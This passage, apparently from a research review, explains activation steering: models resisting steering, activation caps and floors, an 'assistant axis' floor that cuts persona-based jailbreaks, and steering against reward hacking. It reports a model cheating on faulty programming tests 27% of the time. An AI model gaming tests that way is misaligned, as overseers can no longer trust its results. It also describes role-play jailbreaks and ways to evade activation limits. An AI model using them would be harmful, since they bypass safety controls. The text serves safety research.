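Fonseca Rivera and Africa traced the detection in Gemma to later layers, which gradually turned the changes caused by different vectors towards one shared direction. The model can use this direction to report the vector, but doesn't seem to use it to cancel the vector's effect. People may have a similar limitation, since telling them where a distractor would appear did not help them ignore it.

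Llama-3.3-70B sometimes resists steering without being trained to. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that the model broke off and started again in 7.4% of 4,877 trials with irrelevant steering. The new attempt was better in about half of these, or 3.8% of all trials. When the prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, successful recoveries rose to 14.8%. A single sentence in the prompt thus made the same steering less effective, although the model still failed to recover in most trials.

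Another experiment measured how much on-topic text helps. The researchers took 447 successful recoveries and compared three ways of continuing an answer with the steering still on:

| What came before the steered continuation | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| On-topic text from the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| The steered model's own correction | 54.5 |

The second row is good evidence that context can partly outweigh a fixed amount of steering, because only the preceding text changed. The third row suggests that another factor is involved when the model corrects itself. But the researchers selected these cases because the model recovered, which probably raises the score.

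The model may also have internal mechanisms that help it recover. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features had no such effect. The reduction was modest and the features were a mixed group, so it is hard to say what they do. Both attackers and developers trying to make a model safer would face this resistance when steering its activations.

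### Limiting a value instead of adding or erasing

A third kind of edit limits an activation's component along a direction. A cap lowers the component to the limit if the component is above it, and a floor raises the component to the limit if the component is below it. With a limit of 1 on the first coordinate, a cap changes (3, 4) to (1, 4) but leaves (0, 4) alone, while a floor leaves (3, 4) alone but changes (0, 4) to (1, 4). Gated removal is a cap with a limit of zero.

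Setting a floor on the target's component is a form of amplification, but the context can't outweigh it along that direction, because the edit adds whatever is needed to reach the floor. If the context pushes the component down to −10, a floor at 1 adds 11. Whether the context can outweigh an edit therefore depends on whether the edit adjusts to the activation, not on whether it amplifies or suppresses. Both floors and caps should still fail when the behaviour can also depend on another direction.

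Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a floor to keep models in their usual role as a helpful assistant. They recorded activations while each model played 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate. The axis is the mean activation for the default assistant minus the mean for the characters. The edit, which they call activation capping, is

h′ = h − min(h·v − τ, 0)v

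where v points along the axis and τ is the lowest value allowed. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the values in their recordings, which was close to the average for the default assistant. Limiting a single layer was not enough, so they limited 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

They tested these two models on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt that asked the model to play a character likely to answer it. Such prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models in the study, compared with less than 5% for the questions alone. The floor cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best of many settings using the same kinds of test, so the result may be slightly optimistic. Adding a fixed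 amount of the axis also reduced harmful answers, so we can't conclude that the floor works better.

Even so, a reduction of 60% leaves many successful attacks. The floor guarantees a minimum value along the axis at the layers it edits, so the remaining harmful answers must depend on something else, such as other directions or later layers. Another experiment supports this. When Qwen played an angel or a demon, its activations were about equally far from the assistant's along the axis, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon. The suppression account predicts this kind of failure for removal, but here it affects an edit that amplifies.

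*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) compared addition, caps and floors on programming problems with faulty tests, which Qwen3.5-27B could pass only by cheating. The model cheated 27% of the time without steering. Adding a vector trained to favour honest solutions over cheating reduced this to 0%, and caps on cheating directions reduced it to 3% or less. A floor that kept the model's reasoning close to a written set of principles tended to work less well.

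The floors used a different vector from the caps, so comparing them doesn't show whether suppressing cheating is easier than amplifying honesty. The most successful edit was a fixed push, but no attacker tried to overpower it in these tests. Just putting the principles in the prompt reduced cheating to 2%, although Meek and colleagues warn that adversarial prompts could undo most of that benefit.

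Limits also have a practical weakness, since settings chosen for one kind of text may not suit another. When Meek and colleagues moved from programming to ordinary questions, the typical activations were different, so they had to use 91 of their 400 examples to choose new settings. A limit only changes activations that cross it, so an attacker could avoid the edit instead of overpowering it by finding a kind of text where the unwanted behaviour occurs below a cap, or where a floor is too low to matter.
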